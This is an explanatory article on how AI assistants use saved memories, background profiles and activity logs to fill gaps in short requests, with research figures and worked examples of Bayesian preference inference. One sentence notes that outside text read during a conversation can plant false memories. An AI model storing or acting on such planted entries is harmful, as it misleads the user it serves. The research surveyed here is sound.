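# Memory and learned user models as substitutes for explicit instructions to AI assistants

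## What a short request leaves out, and what assistants use to fill the gap

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks described in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are among the best known, and Meta added a rival, Muse, in September 2026. Early versions kept nothing from previous conversations, so a user who had explained their job or diet on Monday had to explain it again on Tuesday. Current versions keep notes about their users, build profiles from past conversations and, with permission, read mail and calendars. They use this information to fill in what a new request leaves out.

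The request "Book dinner for tomorrow night" gives the date and the rough time of day, but not the restaurant, the exact time, the size of the party or the budget. An assistant with nothing else to go on has to ask about each of these or guess. Researchers call such a request underspecified, meaning that it leaves out details that determine the right outcome for the particular user.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents that operate a phone, gives the example "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The restaurant is an inferable detail because the agent can identify it from a log of past reservations, and asking about it would only waste the user's time. The time and the number of guests are ask-only details because they are specific to tomorrow's booking, so no log contains them and only the user can supply them.

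The plain dinner request is harder in one respect, because "dinner" doesn't point the agent towards past bookings as "my usual restaurant" does. Someone who has eaten at the same trattoria every Thursday since spring may want to go back or may be tired of it. So even the choice of restaurant, which looks like the easiest detail to infer, depends on assuming that the user wants to repeat past choices.

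### Four sources, from the user's words outward

An assistant can draw on four sources besides the request. They differ in who produced them, and so in how far each is from the user's own words.

The source closest to the user is a standing text they wrote themselves. OpenAI calls its version custom instructions, which OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes as direct guidance from the user about what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond. Google calls its version saved info, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says the user types what Gemini should remember into a settings page. A user might write, "For dinner bookings, stay under $50 a head and never before 7:30." Like the request, this is an explicit instruction, since the user said it and it concerns what is to be done. It settles the budget and narrows the time. The drawback is that the user has to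 foresee the need, write the rule, and remember to change it when their circumstances change.

Assistants also use saved memories, each a single stored note about the user. Users ask for some of these notes, which are then close to dictation. The system writes others on its own initiative, choosing which remark to keep and how to word it. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a parent who mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish. When the parent later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat, though the parent never gave the remark as an instruction about cards. Similarly, a note reading "vegetarian", saved during a chat about recipes, could lead an assistant to rule out a steakhouse when the user later asks where to eat.

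A synthesised profile is further removed from explicit instructions. The system composes this summary in the background from many conversations and keeps revising it, so its sentences need not match anything the user typed. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of its latest memory system, gives an example in which a user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. The answer recommends restaurants that take reservations for the first evening, citing the user's dislike of cramped solo seating, and ranks the city's hawker centres (large, cheap, crowded food halls) last among its suggestions. The request did not mention seating. OpenAI's description of this imaginary traveller mentions a preference for quiet dinners over crowded bars, which is not quite the same, and OpenAI does not explain whether the user also mentioned disliking cramped seating or the system inferred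 it from that preference. Either way, the profile supplied a criterion for choosing a restaurant, which a request like "Book dinner for tomorrow night" lacks.

The activity history is furthest from the user's own words because it mostly records actions, such as bookings, purchases, rides and workouts. It also includes messages, but the user wrote those to other people. Ning and colleagues gave their agents a log of 3,051 events from 26 phone apps for an invented user named Jordan Avery. People book a restaurant to eat there, not to tell an assistant their tastes, so six bookings at one restaurant are equally consistent with the user loving the food and with a partner always choosing the place.

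The further information is from the user's own words, the more the system has to interpret it before applying it to the request, but it isn't necessarily less reliable. A card statement shows what someone spends on dinner more accurately than most people could say if asked, while a user's standing instructions may be two years out of date.

A system's user model is everything it stores or infers about a user and uses to predict what they want. Products combine this information from several sources. *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and content from connected apps such as Gmail as inputs to a single feature, and ChatGPT selects what seems relevant to each response. The same page notes that dietary preferences or location can refine a web search for a restaurant. A rule the user wrote and a guess the system made can therefore shape the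 same search results.

### From learning agents to background profiles

The idea is much older than chatbots. Ning and colleagues trace it to two papers from the 1990s, among others. *Learning Interface Agents* (1993), by Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok of MIT, described software assistants for scheduling meetings and handling email. These agents learned by imitating what the user did in similar situations, from corrections after a wrong action, and from hypothetical examples the user supplied. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, described interfaces in which either the person or the program may take the next step. His program LookOut read an incoming email, estimated how likely it was that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked, or went ahead, depending on the estimate.

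Both programs relied on observed behaviour, whereas chatbots started with what users said and expanded from there. OpenAI began testing saved memories in February 2024 and launched them that April. The system saved memories only during a conversation, and mostly in response to strong cues such as a request to remember an upcoming trip. OpenAI later said that this was like talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else, and that the notes went out of date.

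On 10 April 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations, at first for paying subscribers. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI was making this the default. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food, which may influence the answer when they next ask what to have for lunch. Under the 2024 design, ChatGPT probably would not have kept that remark, since nobody asked it to. In June 2025 free users received a lighter version that covers only recent conversations.

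The third step came in June 2026, when OpenAI made the background profile the core of the system. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the profile as continuous prose under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, which replaced the old list of separate facts. The system also updates the profile as time passes, so a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went. According to OpenAI's scores, reported by The Decoder, correct recall of facts about the user rose from 41.5 percent with the 2024 system to 67.9 percent in 2025 and 82.8 percent in 2026. The score for taking preferences into account rose from 31.4 to 71.3 percent. These are OpenAI's tests of its own product, and they imply that the newest system still fails on preferences in more than a quarter of test cases. Such a failure matters when, for example, the system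 books a restaurant where a guest cannot eat.

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction in how it stores memories. Its older system wrote a single summary of the user's chats and refreshed it every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that the current system saves separate topics during the conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the new date will be available in the next chat without the user having to ask. So there is no industry consensus on whether a user model should be a single summary or a set of separate topics.

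### What is on by default in late 2026

The companies have largely converged on having memory on from the start. Individual subscribers had to switch on Claude's automatic memory when it reached them in October 2025, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Brings Automatic Memory to Claude Pro and Max Users* (2025). Free users gained access in March 2026, and Anthropic's help page now lists memory as on by default for the free plan and every individual paid plan. It also starts on for each member in most business organisations created since 31 October 2026. According to Google's help pages, each new Gemini chat begins with Personal Intelligence, its personalisation feature, switched on. OpenAI had memory on by default in every market except the European Union by June 2025, according to the technology site BGR. Meta built memory into Muse from the beginning, and promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026)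 that the agent will act on details a person mentioned only once.

Defaults also determine which gaps an assistant can fill. Claude does not store health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user turns on a separate setting. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* uses a gluten allergy as its example of something Claude will take into account once the setting is on. With the setting off, a user who mentioned the allergy in an earlier chat cannot rely on Claude's memory to account for it when choosing a restaurant. This protects privacy, but the user has to mention the allergy again to avoid a meal that could make them ill.

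Mail and calendars work differently, because the user generally has to grant access first. Since May 2026, ChatGPT's default model has drawn on Gmail if the user connects it, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Google's *Make the switch* describes Gemini using Gmail, Photos, Search history and past chats, also with the user's permission. Muse has the widest reach of the three. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* lists email, calendar, payments, health, shopping and the smart home among the kinds of app it can use, with the user choosing which to connect. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* adds that Muse connects to Instagram and Facebook to learn about its user, and that people can link it to the reservation service OpenTable. A user who connects all of these gives Muse a record of where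 they eat, some evidence of what they like, and the means to book a table.

That last part is new. Until recently a user model mostly shaped what an assistant wrote, and the user could ignore a bad suggestion. Three of the four companies now offer personal agents that combine the user model with the power to act:

- OpenAI's agents, called dots, became available to subscribers of the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises that they learn what matters to the user and "find ways to help before you ask". One example is a dot that notices a price drop on a television the user has already bought and prepares a refund request for approval.
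- Anthropic's agent, Claude Duet, is a research preview with a waitlist for paying subscribers in the United States. It works with Gmail and Google Calendar, and Anthropic's *Claude Duet* promises that the user's existing Claude memory is there from the first message.
- Meta's Muse is free for most uses. The launch post has it suggesting a menu for a dinner party and recalling the friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations.

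Google offers a daily brief in Gemini alongside its memory and connected-app features.

All three agents stop for approval at certain points. Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions, and Meta gives sending an email and making a purchase as examples. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that subscribers in the United States approve a dot's purchases through a payment feature called ChatGPT Wallet. Booking a table for two often involves neither an email nor a purchase, so an agent handling the dinner request could choose the restaurant, time and number of guests from its user model and complete the booking without reaching either of Meta's named checkpoints. When an agent does ask for approval, it has already filled the gaps, so the user sees a finished proposal instead of a question the agent might have asked.

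The companies' descriptions of memory changed along with the products. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026), an essay on how firms have marketed the feature, starts with OpenAI's modest claim in February 2024 that memory saves people from repeating information. By April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was writing about systems that "get to know you over your life", and Microsoft was promising that its assistant would remember who a person is as well as what they said. Gaertner accepts that not having to repeat information is a real relief for someone with two children and a business to run, but argues that the stored account contains more of the system's interpretations than of what people said.

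Memory and learned user models can be seen as saving users from having to repeat themselves, but also as letting the system decide what users meant.

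## How conversations become stored memories

Before an assistant can fill a gap from memory, the system has to have stored something, and storing involves two choices: which details to keep and how to word them. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, give a compact notation for the process. A writer W reads the user's input U together with the existing store of memories M, and adds whatever it selects:

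M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

In a later session, a retriever R picks out the entries that seem relevant to a new input U′, and the language model G composes the answer y from the new input and those entries:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The input U includes the user's request and any document or web page that comes with it, so W also reads text that the user didn't write, which is how outsiders can plant memories. In these equations, G gets information about the earlier conversation only from the entries that W wrote. If W leaves out a qualification, R cannot find it and G cannot use it.

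The symbol ∪ means that new entries join the old ones. Taken literally, it describes a store that only grows, but most real systems also revise and delete entries. They differ a good deal in how they do this and in what prompts them to write to the store.

For example, a user who generally likes lively places might type, "My mother's visiting and her hearing isn't great, so find us somewhere quiet for dinner tonight." The request for quiet applies only to that evening and is due to the mother's hearing. A month later, the same user is meeting friends and types, "Book dinner for tomorrow night." Whether the assistant now looks for a quiet restaurant depends largely on what W produced from the earlier remark.

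### Notes written during the chat

In the simplest design, the model that answers the user also writes the memories. Pulipaka and colleagues put ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in this group. In ChatGPT's saved-memory system, the model uses a tool called bio to store, update or delete notes. It does this when the user asks, or when it predicts that a detail will be useful later. Each note is usually a sentence about the user, without the conversation around it.

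From the dinner remark, the model might save "User prefers quiet restaurants." That note omits the evening, the mother and the reason, and its present tense turns a wish for tonight into a general taste. In this design, the wording of a note can be enough to turn a passing comment into a standing preference. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which someone asked ChatGPT, "Give me bands like Nirvana", and it saved "User likes Nirvana." That's a fair guess, but the person could have been making a playlist for a friend.

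A saved note stays the same until a later conversation leads the model to change it. According to 爱范儿's *ChatGPT这个“做梦”功能，我希望所有AI都来抄* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, ChatGPT keeps the list manageable by ranking notes by how recent they are and how often the user talks about the subject, then moving the less important ones into the background. The ranking does not take into account whether a note is still true.

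Dash and colleagues studied what the bio tool had saved about real people. The GDPR, the European data protection law, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Eighty regular ChatGPT users from the survey platform Prolific exercised this right and donated their histories. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, and nearly all lived in Europe or the United States. The researchers searched the files for the confirmation message that follows a change to the store, then traced back to the text of the note and the user message just before it.

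Of the 80 donors, 65 had stored memories, 2,050 in total. These came from 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 user messages, so even in conversations where ChatGPT saved something, it did so after about one user message in eleven.

To find out who had initiated each memory, the researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "store", "save" and "add to memory". Only 84 of the 2,050 memories, or 4%, followed a request found this way. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT wrote the other 96% unilaterally. The true share could be somewhat lower, because people can ask for a memory in other words. The researchers' example words are also all English, while 30 of the 65 donors mainly used other languages. But the search would have had to miss hundreds of requests for the share to be much lower.

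The researchers then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify the memories. It labeled 28% as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it, and 52% as containing psychological content. Psychological content meant any of seven kinds of mental state, including emotions, desires, intentions and beliefs. For example, one memory recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions.

Two of the researchers checked samples by hand. They agreed with each other on psychological content 96% of the time, and with the model 93% of the time. For personal data, they checked 100 English memories and agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74% of the time. The 28% figure for personal data is therefore less certain than the 52% figure for psychological content.

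The most common psychological category was desires, which covers preferences, wishes and goals. It appeared in 73% of the memories with psychological content, or nearly two in five of all memories. The tool therefore often recorded what people wanted, although people seldom asked it to.

The study also reports that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what the user said, but it measures this loosely. The figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history, which includes earlier memories. The share was 47% when the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, and 63% when they added the user's previous messages in the same conversation. A long history contains most common words anyway, so part of the increase is weak evidence that the memories are accurate.

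In a second test, based on meaning, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's full history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Two researchers checked 50 memories and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. Some of the low ratings were probably too low, since GPT-4o had no access to files that users had uploaded. For example, one memory rated unsupported gave the user's name, and the message that triggered it was a request for a cover letter with a file attached.

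These results suggest that ChatGPT seldom made things up, but they are weaker evidence about whether it understood how far a remark was meant to apply. A judge could reasonably call "User prefers quiet restaurants" a logical inference because it shares its key word with the dinner request, even though it is wrong about when and for whom the preference holds. The Nirvana note was rated as weakly supported. But GPT-4o accepted as a logical inference that one man "wants to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet", when he had asked for cheap meal suggestions that would give him more energy through the day. He may have planned a lasting change to his diet or just had a tiring week.

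The method finds only what the bio tool wrote, so the study covers the older saved memories and not the profiles that ChatGPT now composes in the background. The older system is still in use. OpenAI kept saved memories available to Plus and Pro subscribers on the web when it launched the new system in June 2026, according to 爱范儿.

Dash and colleagues also looked at what a less selective system would save. They had smaller, openly available models imitate how ChatGPT writes memories, using examples from only five users. Two of the researchers rated roughly four in five of the imitated memories as very similar to the originals. When the models were run on a test set of about 13,600 messages, the share of memories with personal data rose from 28% to 32–35%, and the share with psychological content rose from 52% to 55–59%. These increases may partly reflect how the messages were selected, because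 the researchers had first removed those in which GPT-4o found no personal data, unless ChatGPT had saved a memory from them. A system that draws memories from everything a user types would hold many more memories, but each would not necessarily contain more sensitive material.

### Entries extracted afterwards

Mem0, a memory system for AI agents, processes the whole conversation. The assistant answers as usual, and a separate program reads the conversation and selects what to keep. According to *QUMem* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), Mem0 cuts each session into chunks of at most 64 messages and 24,000 characters. One call to a language model extracts candidate entries from a chunk, and further calls check the candidates one at a time. The system can then add an entry, update or delete an old one, or leave the store unchanged.

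Processing therefore starts when a chunk of conversation is ready, and no one has to flag a remark as important when it comes up. Regular checks also let the system replace outdated facts. If a user who lived in Leeds mentions their new flat in Bristol, Mem0 can correct the old address instead of keeping both. This takes a lot of computation, and Wang and colleagues measured nearly 15 model calls per chunk. Overwriting also discards history, such as the user's time in Leeds, which could still be relevant if they want a restaurant there when visiting friends.

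From the dinner remark, a system like this might extract three accurate entries: the user's mother is visiting, her hearing is poor, and the user wants a quiet restaurant. But the retriever can pick any of them separately, and a later request for dinner resembles the restaurant entry far more than the one about the mother's hearing. Separating the wish from its reason turns the comment into a standing preference. Chunk boundaries can have the same effect. If the user mentions the mother's hearing at the end of one chunk and asks for a restaurant at the start of the next, the program may never process the two together.

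Wang and colleagues designed their system, QUMem, to avoid such breaks. A small language model compares each user message with the previous one and outputs 1 if both belong to the same event or task, or 0 if a new one has begun. A 0 closes the current episode, whatever its length. A larger model then searches the complete episode three times, each time for a different type of memory.

Factual memories record only what happened. Preference memories record choices, requirements and constraints in a particular context, along with the reasons the user gave. Insight memories record a more general principle behind the user's decisions, which the assistant can apply to new situations. In the paper's example, the fact is that "the user joined a swimming club", the preference is for swimming classes with a supportive environment, and the insight is that the user tends to choose low-pressure places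 to exercise. An assistant could use that insight to suggest a yoga studio or a running group.

Separating the types also helps when remarks stay relevant for different lengths of time. Wang and colleagues imagine a programmer who says in one conversation that they like concise code and that their current project has to work with Python 3.9. The preference for concise code may apply to everything they write afterwards, but the Python requirement ends with the project. A single memory containing both would carry the requirement into later projects.

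QUMem records each memory's provenance, or where it came from, by storing a link to the messages that support it and the position in time of the latest one. It adds to its stores without overwriting them, so the union in Pulipaka and colleagues' equation describes it exactly. An old preference remains beside the newer one that contradicts it, and when a question arrives, the system works out which applies. The store therefore records how the user's preferences developed, but the system has more work to do at retrieval.

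For the dinner remark, a good preference memory under this scheme would be that the user wants a quiet restaurant when eating with their mother, because of her hearing. That is close to what the user meant. The insight is riskier. The system might infer that the user chooses places to suit their companions, which would be valuable to know if true, but one dinner is weak evidence for it. However, QUMem labels the claim as an insight and keeps the messages behind it, so a later step could check how much evidence supports it.

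Wang and colleagues tested the systems on PersonaMem, a benchmark in which a model reads a long conversation history and chooses the best of four possible replies. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, QUMem scored 61.0% overall and Mem0 scored 53.0%. Dividing conversations into episodes helped QUMem a little, as it scored 58.4% without that step. On questions that depend on the user's latest preference, QUMem scored 63.9% and Mem0 scored 60.5%. Both did much better than the 25% expected from guessing, but even QUMem got more than a third of these questions wrong. The scores depend on how well each system retrieves memories as well as how well it writes them. QUMem needed about 81 model calls per 100 messages to build its memories, while Mem0 needed 381.

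Some systems keep a profile in addition to the separate entries. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf, 2025) describes a system in which a model condenses the conversation into a short memory after every exchange and stores it with tags, a timestamp and a list of the five most closely related memories. The system also updates those five when it saves the new memory. This keeps related entries consistent, but an outdated memory that isn't among the five stays unchanged.

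The profile starts as a form with empty categories, including demographic details, interests, preferences, personality traits and tone of conversation, and a model fills them in as the user talks. A blank for personality prompts the model to look for personality traits. An entry such as "quiet restaurants" would also stand out more as the first one under preferences than as one note among hundreds.

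### A profile rewritten in the background

ChatGPT's prose profile of a user comes from a process OpenAI calls "dreaming". It works on many conversations at once, so none of them has to contain a cue to remember something. Repeatedly processing people's histories takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI says it could offer free users a version of adequate quality only after cutting the computation needed to serve them by a factor of about five.

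This design has the best chance of understanding the dinner remark correctly. It can take into account that the mother's visit ended and that the user's other dinner requests were for lively places, and treat the quiet dinner as an exception. But it can also merge the remark with a complaint about an open-plan office and a question about earplugs, and write that the user values quiet, which turns a passing comment into a standing preference. That sentence doesn't show which remarks it came from, so the mistake is harder to spot than the one in the note about quiet restaurants, which the user might trace back to a particular evening.

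Rewriting also addresses staleness, when stored facts are no longer true. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, a user returns home to California from Singapore and asks for take-out that is still open tonight. Without dreaming, ChatGPT assumes that the user is still in Singapore and that it is 5:19 on Sunday morning, so it recommends places there that are open around the clock. With dreaming, the profile records that the trip is over, and ChatGPT lists restaurants near the user's home.

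The update is correct only if the user took the trip. If they cancelled it without telling ChatGPT, the update replaces an outdated plan with a false memory. Preferences are harder to keep current because they have no end date. The passage of time doesn't show whether someone still likes quiet restaurants, so the system has to look for signs of change in what they say or do.

OpenAI tested its 2024, 2025 and 2026 systems on recalling facts, following preferences and staying current. The 2024 system used only saved memories, the 2025 system added an early version of dreaming, and the 2026 system relies on dreaming alone. 爱范儿 reports all nine success rates:

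| Test | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current over time | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

OpenAI tested recall with prompts that require a fact from earlier conversations, such as which camera the user owns when they ask about compatible accessories. It tested preferences by checking, for example, whether a vegetarian who asks for help preparing meals gets vegetarian suggestions. To test whether memory stays current, it used prompts whose correct answer changes over time.

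The biggest improvement was in staying current, and most of it came in 2025, when OpenAI first added background processing. This fits the difference in design, since saved notes mostly stayed unchanged until a later conversation corrected them, whereas dreaming revises the store regularly. The 2026 system still fails a quarter of these tests.

The preference scores are good evidence that ChatGPT has become better at applying what users have told it. The gains are large, and at least some of them probably carry over to ordinary use. But if OpenAI's developers improved the system using prompts like those in their test, the scores could overstate how well it handles real requests. The scores also can't be used to compare ChatGPT with Claude or Gemini.

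The test also measures success narrowly. In each of OpenAI's worked examples, the remembered detail belongs in the answer. A high score on such cases does not show that the system would leave out a preference when it is irrelevant, and a system that brought up everything it knew in every reply might do quite well. OpenAI lists three kinds of preference: instructions about how to respond, personal constraints such as being vegetarian, and implicit preferences, such as wanting local suggestions because one lives near San Francisco. The single score does not show how performance varies between them, although "I'm vegetarian" leaves far less to interpret than a remark about one dinner.

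Measuring adherence also requires knowing what the user prefers. That is easy when a user has said they are vegetarian, and much harder when the system inferred the preference from a passing comment. If testers treated "prefers quiet restaurants" in the profile as correct, they would count a booking at a quiet restaurant as a success, even on a night when the user was meeting friends and wanted somewhere lively.

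## How preferences are inferred from past behaviour

An activity history records what a user chose but seldom why, so an assistant choosing a restaurant must infer the user's tastes from past bookings. The standard mathematical method for this is Bayesian inference, which shows how strong a conclusion a given history can support. Researchers also use it as a standard for judging language models, which make their guesses by other means.

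### The calculation behind a guess

Let θ (theta) stand for the user's preferences and D for the history of their choices. Bayes' rule is:

P(θ | D) ∝ P(D | θ) × P(θ)

The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior, P(θ), is the probability assigned to each possible set of preferences before looking at the history. The likelihood, P(D | θ), is how probable the observed choices would be if the user had those preferences. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the posterior, P(θ | D), which is the probability of each set of preferences given the history.

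The likelihood needs an assumption about how people turn preferences into choices. Nobody picks their favourite every time, so the usual assumption is noisy choice: people choose better options more often, but not always. In symbols:

P(choose j | θ) = exp(β U(j, θ)) / Σ exp(β U(l, θ))

U(j, θ) is the utility of option j, or how good it is for someone with preferences θ. The exponential function exp turns every utility into a positive number, and the sum Σ runs over all the available options l. The number β measures how reliably the user picks the better option. When β is zero, they choose at random, and when it is very high, they almost always choose the best option. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) applies a version of this rule to travel and shopping. It calculates utility by multiplying each feature, such as price or travel time, by how much the user cares about it, and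 adding up the results.

Suppose a user chooses among four restaurants and either likes the trattoria better than each of the others by 2 units of utility or has no favourite. With β at 1, a fan of the trattoria would choose it 71% of the time and a user with no favourite 25% of the time. If the system starts with both possibilities equally likely, one booking at the trattoria raises the probability that the user is a fan from 50% to 74%, and three bookings raise it to 96%. A fourth booking somewhere else lowers it only to 90%, because a fan would still choose another restaurant 29% of the time.

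With a long record of one kind of choice, a system can skip the utilities and estimate directly how often the user picks each option. The prior then works like a few imaginary past bookings. A common choice is to add half a booking to every option:

estimated probability = (times chosen + 0.5) / (total bookings + 0.5 × number of options)

If a log contains 20 dinners at four restaurants, 18 of them at the trattoria, adding half a count to each restaurant gives a probability of 18.5/22, or 0.84, that the next booking will be there. If 8 of the dinners were for two people and the log has five possible party sizes, the same method gives 8.5/22.5, or 0.38, for a party of two. The half counts make little difference here, but they matter when the log is short. After a single booking, the raw share for that restaurant is 100%, but the estimate with half counts is 1.5/3, or 0.5.

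The trattoria is a good guess, with a probability of 0.84, but it would be wrong about one time in six. Whether that is high enough to book without asking depends on how serious a mistake would be. A table for two would be wrong more often than right, so the assistant has to ask about the party size. A longer log would not help, because ten times as many bookings in the same proportions would still give a table for two a probability of only 0.40.

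The formula also does not specify which past bookings to count. If tomorrow is a Saturday and the user's only two Saturday dinners were at other restaurants, applying it to Saturdays alone gives the trattoria 0.5/4, or 0.13.

### When the preference has changed

Simply counting past choices gives a booking from three years ago the same weight as one from last week. Suppose a traveller took the window seat on 12 flights and then the aisle seat on the 4 most recent ones. An assistant relying on the raw count would keep booking window seats, even though the traveller has apparently switched to the aisle.

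One remedy is to give older choices less weight. If each flight counts 0.7 times as much as the one after it, the last four flights have weights of 1, 0.7, 0.49 and 0.34, for an aisle total of about 2.5. The twelve window flights total 0.8. With the half counts added, the estimated probability of an aisle seat rises from 0.26 to 0.70.

The drawback of this responsiveness is that two trips on which the window seats had sold out would be enough to reverse the assistant's choice. With the same discount, the aisle leads by 1.7 to 1.6 after two aisle flights. The weights also never add up to more than 3.3 flights, however long the history, so someone who has taken the window for twenty years would look hardly more settled than someone who has done so since spring.

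The best discount for age depends on how quickly a preference tends to change. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) therefore have a language model choose a separate rate for each statement about the user. The system multiplies a statement's relevance by exp(−2αt), where t is its age in days and α is the chosen rate. At α = 0.1, a statement keeps 82% of its relevance after a day and 25% after a week, while at α = 0.5 it keeps 37% after a day. Such rates suit a record of what someone is working on this week better than a lasting preference, such as which aeroplane seat they like.

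QUMem, the memory system that keeps old preferences beside new ones, retrieves earlier and later statements of a preference, along with any reasons for the change. A language model then judges which statement now applies, so older ones are not discounted by a fixed amount. Wang and colleagues report that QUMem scored 61.1% on benchmark questions about how a preference had developed, compared with 50.6% for Mem0. Reasons can be more informative than any weighting of past choices. If a traveller says they moved to the aisle after a knee operation, that is a much better clue to how long the change will last than four seat choices could be.

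### What language models do instead

A language model reading a user's history predicts the words of a reply from the text it is given, without carrying out these sums explicitly. Some researchers argue that this amounts to Bayesian inference. According to *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning, a model trained on text from many kinds of source learns to identify which kind it is reading and to predict accordingly, as if it had computed a posterior. But the review also notes that real models only partly pass tests of this idea. For example, their predictions can change when the same examples appear in a different order.

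Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) compared language models with an ideal Bayesian assistant in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They created 624 simulated users, each with fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user had chosen. The ideal assistant improved steadily, but most of the models hardly improved after the first round. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option.

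The models included Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, which are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how well today's assistants would do. The finding about training is more lasting. Models trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations did better than models trained on the users' actual choices, even though the recommendations were educated guesses and often wrong in the early rounds.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, confirmed this with Gemma 2, one of the same models. The version trained on guesses agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. The untrained model was close to the 33% expected from chance. A likely explanation is that correct answers teach a model what users chose, while guesses also teach it how much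 it can reasonably conclude from the evidence so far.

More recent tests suggest that larger models infer preferences better in some respects. In *BayesBench* (2026), they became increasingly sure of a new user's type as they saw more film ratings, even with the titles hidden. They were still less accurate than the Bayesian calculation, and when the evidence was lopsided, their estimates were sometimes too extreme. For example, if 18 of the 20 dinners in a user's history were at one restaurant, a model might treat a probability of 0.84 as near certainty.

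### Learning from edits

An influential early design for inferring preferences from a user's corrections came from Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. They called the general framework PRELUDE and their algorithm CIPHER. It works in four steps:

1. The program finds the past tasks most similar to the current one and retrieves the preferences it inferred from them.
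2. A language model merges these into one description, such as "bullet points, brief", and writes a draft to match.
3. The user edits the draft. The program counts how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the user inserted, deleted or replaced.
4. If the user changed little, the program stores the description it used. Otherwise it asks the model what preference would best explain the edits and stores the answer.

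Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 tasks, using GPT-4 to simulate a user whose preferences depended on the type of document. For example, the user wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. CIPHER reduced the user's editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that learned nothing.

A simpler method inferred one preference from the early edits and applied it to every document. For summaries, this increased editing by 35% compared with learning nothing. Applying a preference regardless of context can therefore be worse than ignoring the user's preferences altogether. A note such as "User prefers quiet restaurants" carries the same risk if it is applied to every occasion.

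Fewer edits did not always mean that the program had inferred the user's preferences correctly. For the version of CIPHER that needed the least editing on emails, the description it produced was closest to the right preference only 36% of the time, while guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The preferences for different emails overlapped, so a draft could please the user for reasons the description left out.

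The simulated user also edited only to satisfy its preferences, whereas real people may also edit to correct a fact or because they have changed their mind. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats real edits as reasonably good feedback, since users have a stake in solving their own problem. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which concerns doctors' corrections to clinical notes, warns against assuming that every edit is a sound example to learn from. Even an edit that improves the document may not reveal a lasting preference.

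In *Promptile*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,445 prompts from nine experienced ChatGPT users, who thought a way of prompting was worth saving only if it kept producing good results. The paper's system therefore looks for requests that users refined or that proved effective, and filters out one-off instructions. By that standard, a single request for a quiet restaurant would not be worth saving.

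### Learning from everything on the screen

The general user model (GUM) built by Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues draws on screenshots, emails and other records of computer use, not just conversations with a chatbot. A language model uses these records to write statements about the user, each with a confidence score and a link to the evidence. When a new statement resembles an older one, the language model revises them together.

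In the paper's running example, one statement was that the user periodically looked at ice cream recipes while writing, and another was that they had sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. Each had a confidence of 6 out of 10. The revised statement, with a confidence of 10, was that ice cream recipes regularly distracted the user. This revision functions like a Bayesian update, but the language model assigns the new score directly, and two statements are weak evidence for a score of 10.

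To test the system, 18 people each built a general user model (GUM) from their last 200 emails and judged a sample of the statements it produced. They rated 76% of the statements accurate, including all those with the highest confidence. The GUMs had a Brier score of 0.17. This score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. Giving every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18, so on average the individual confidence scores added little.

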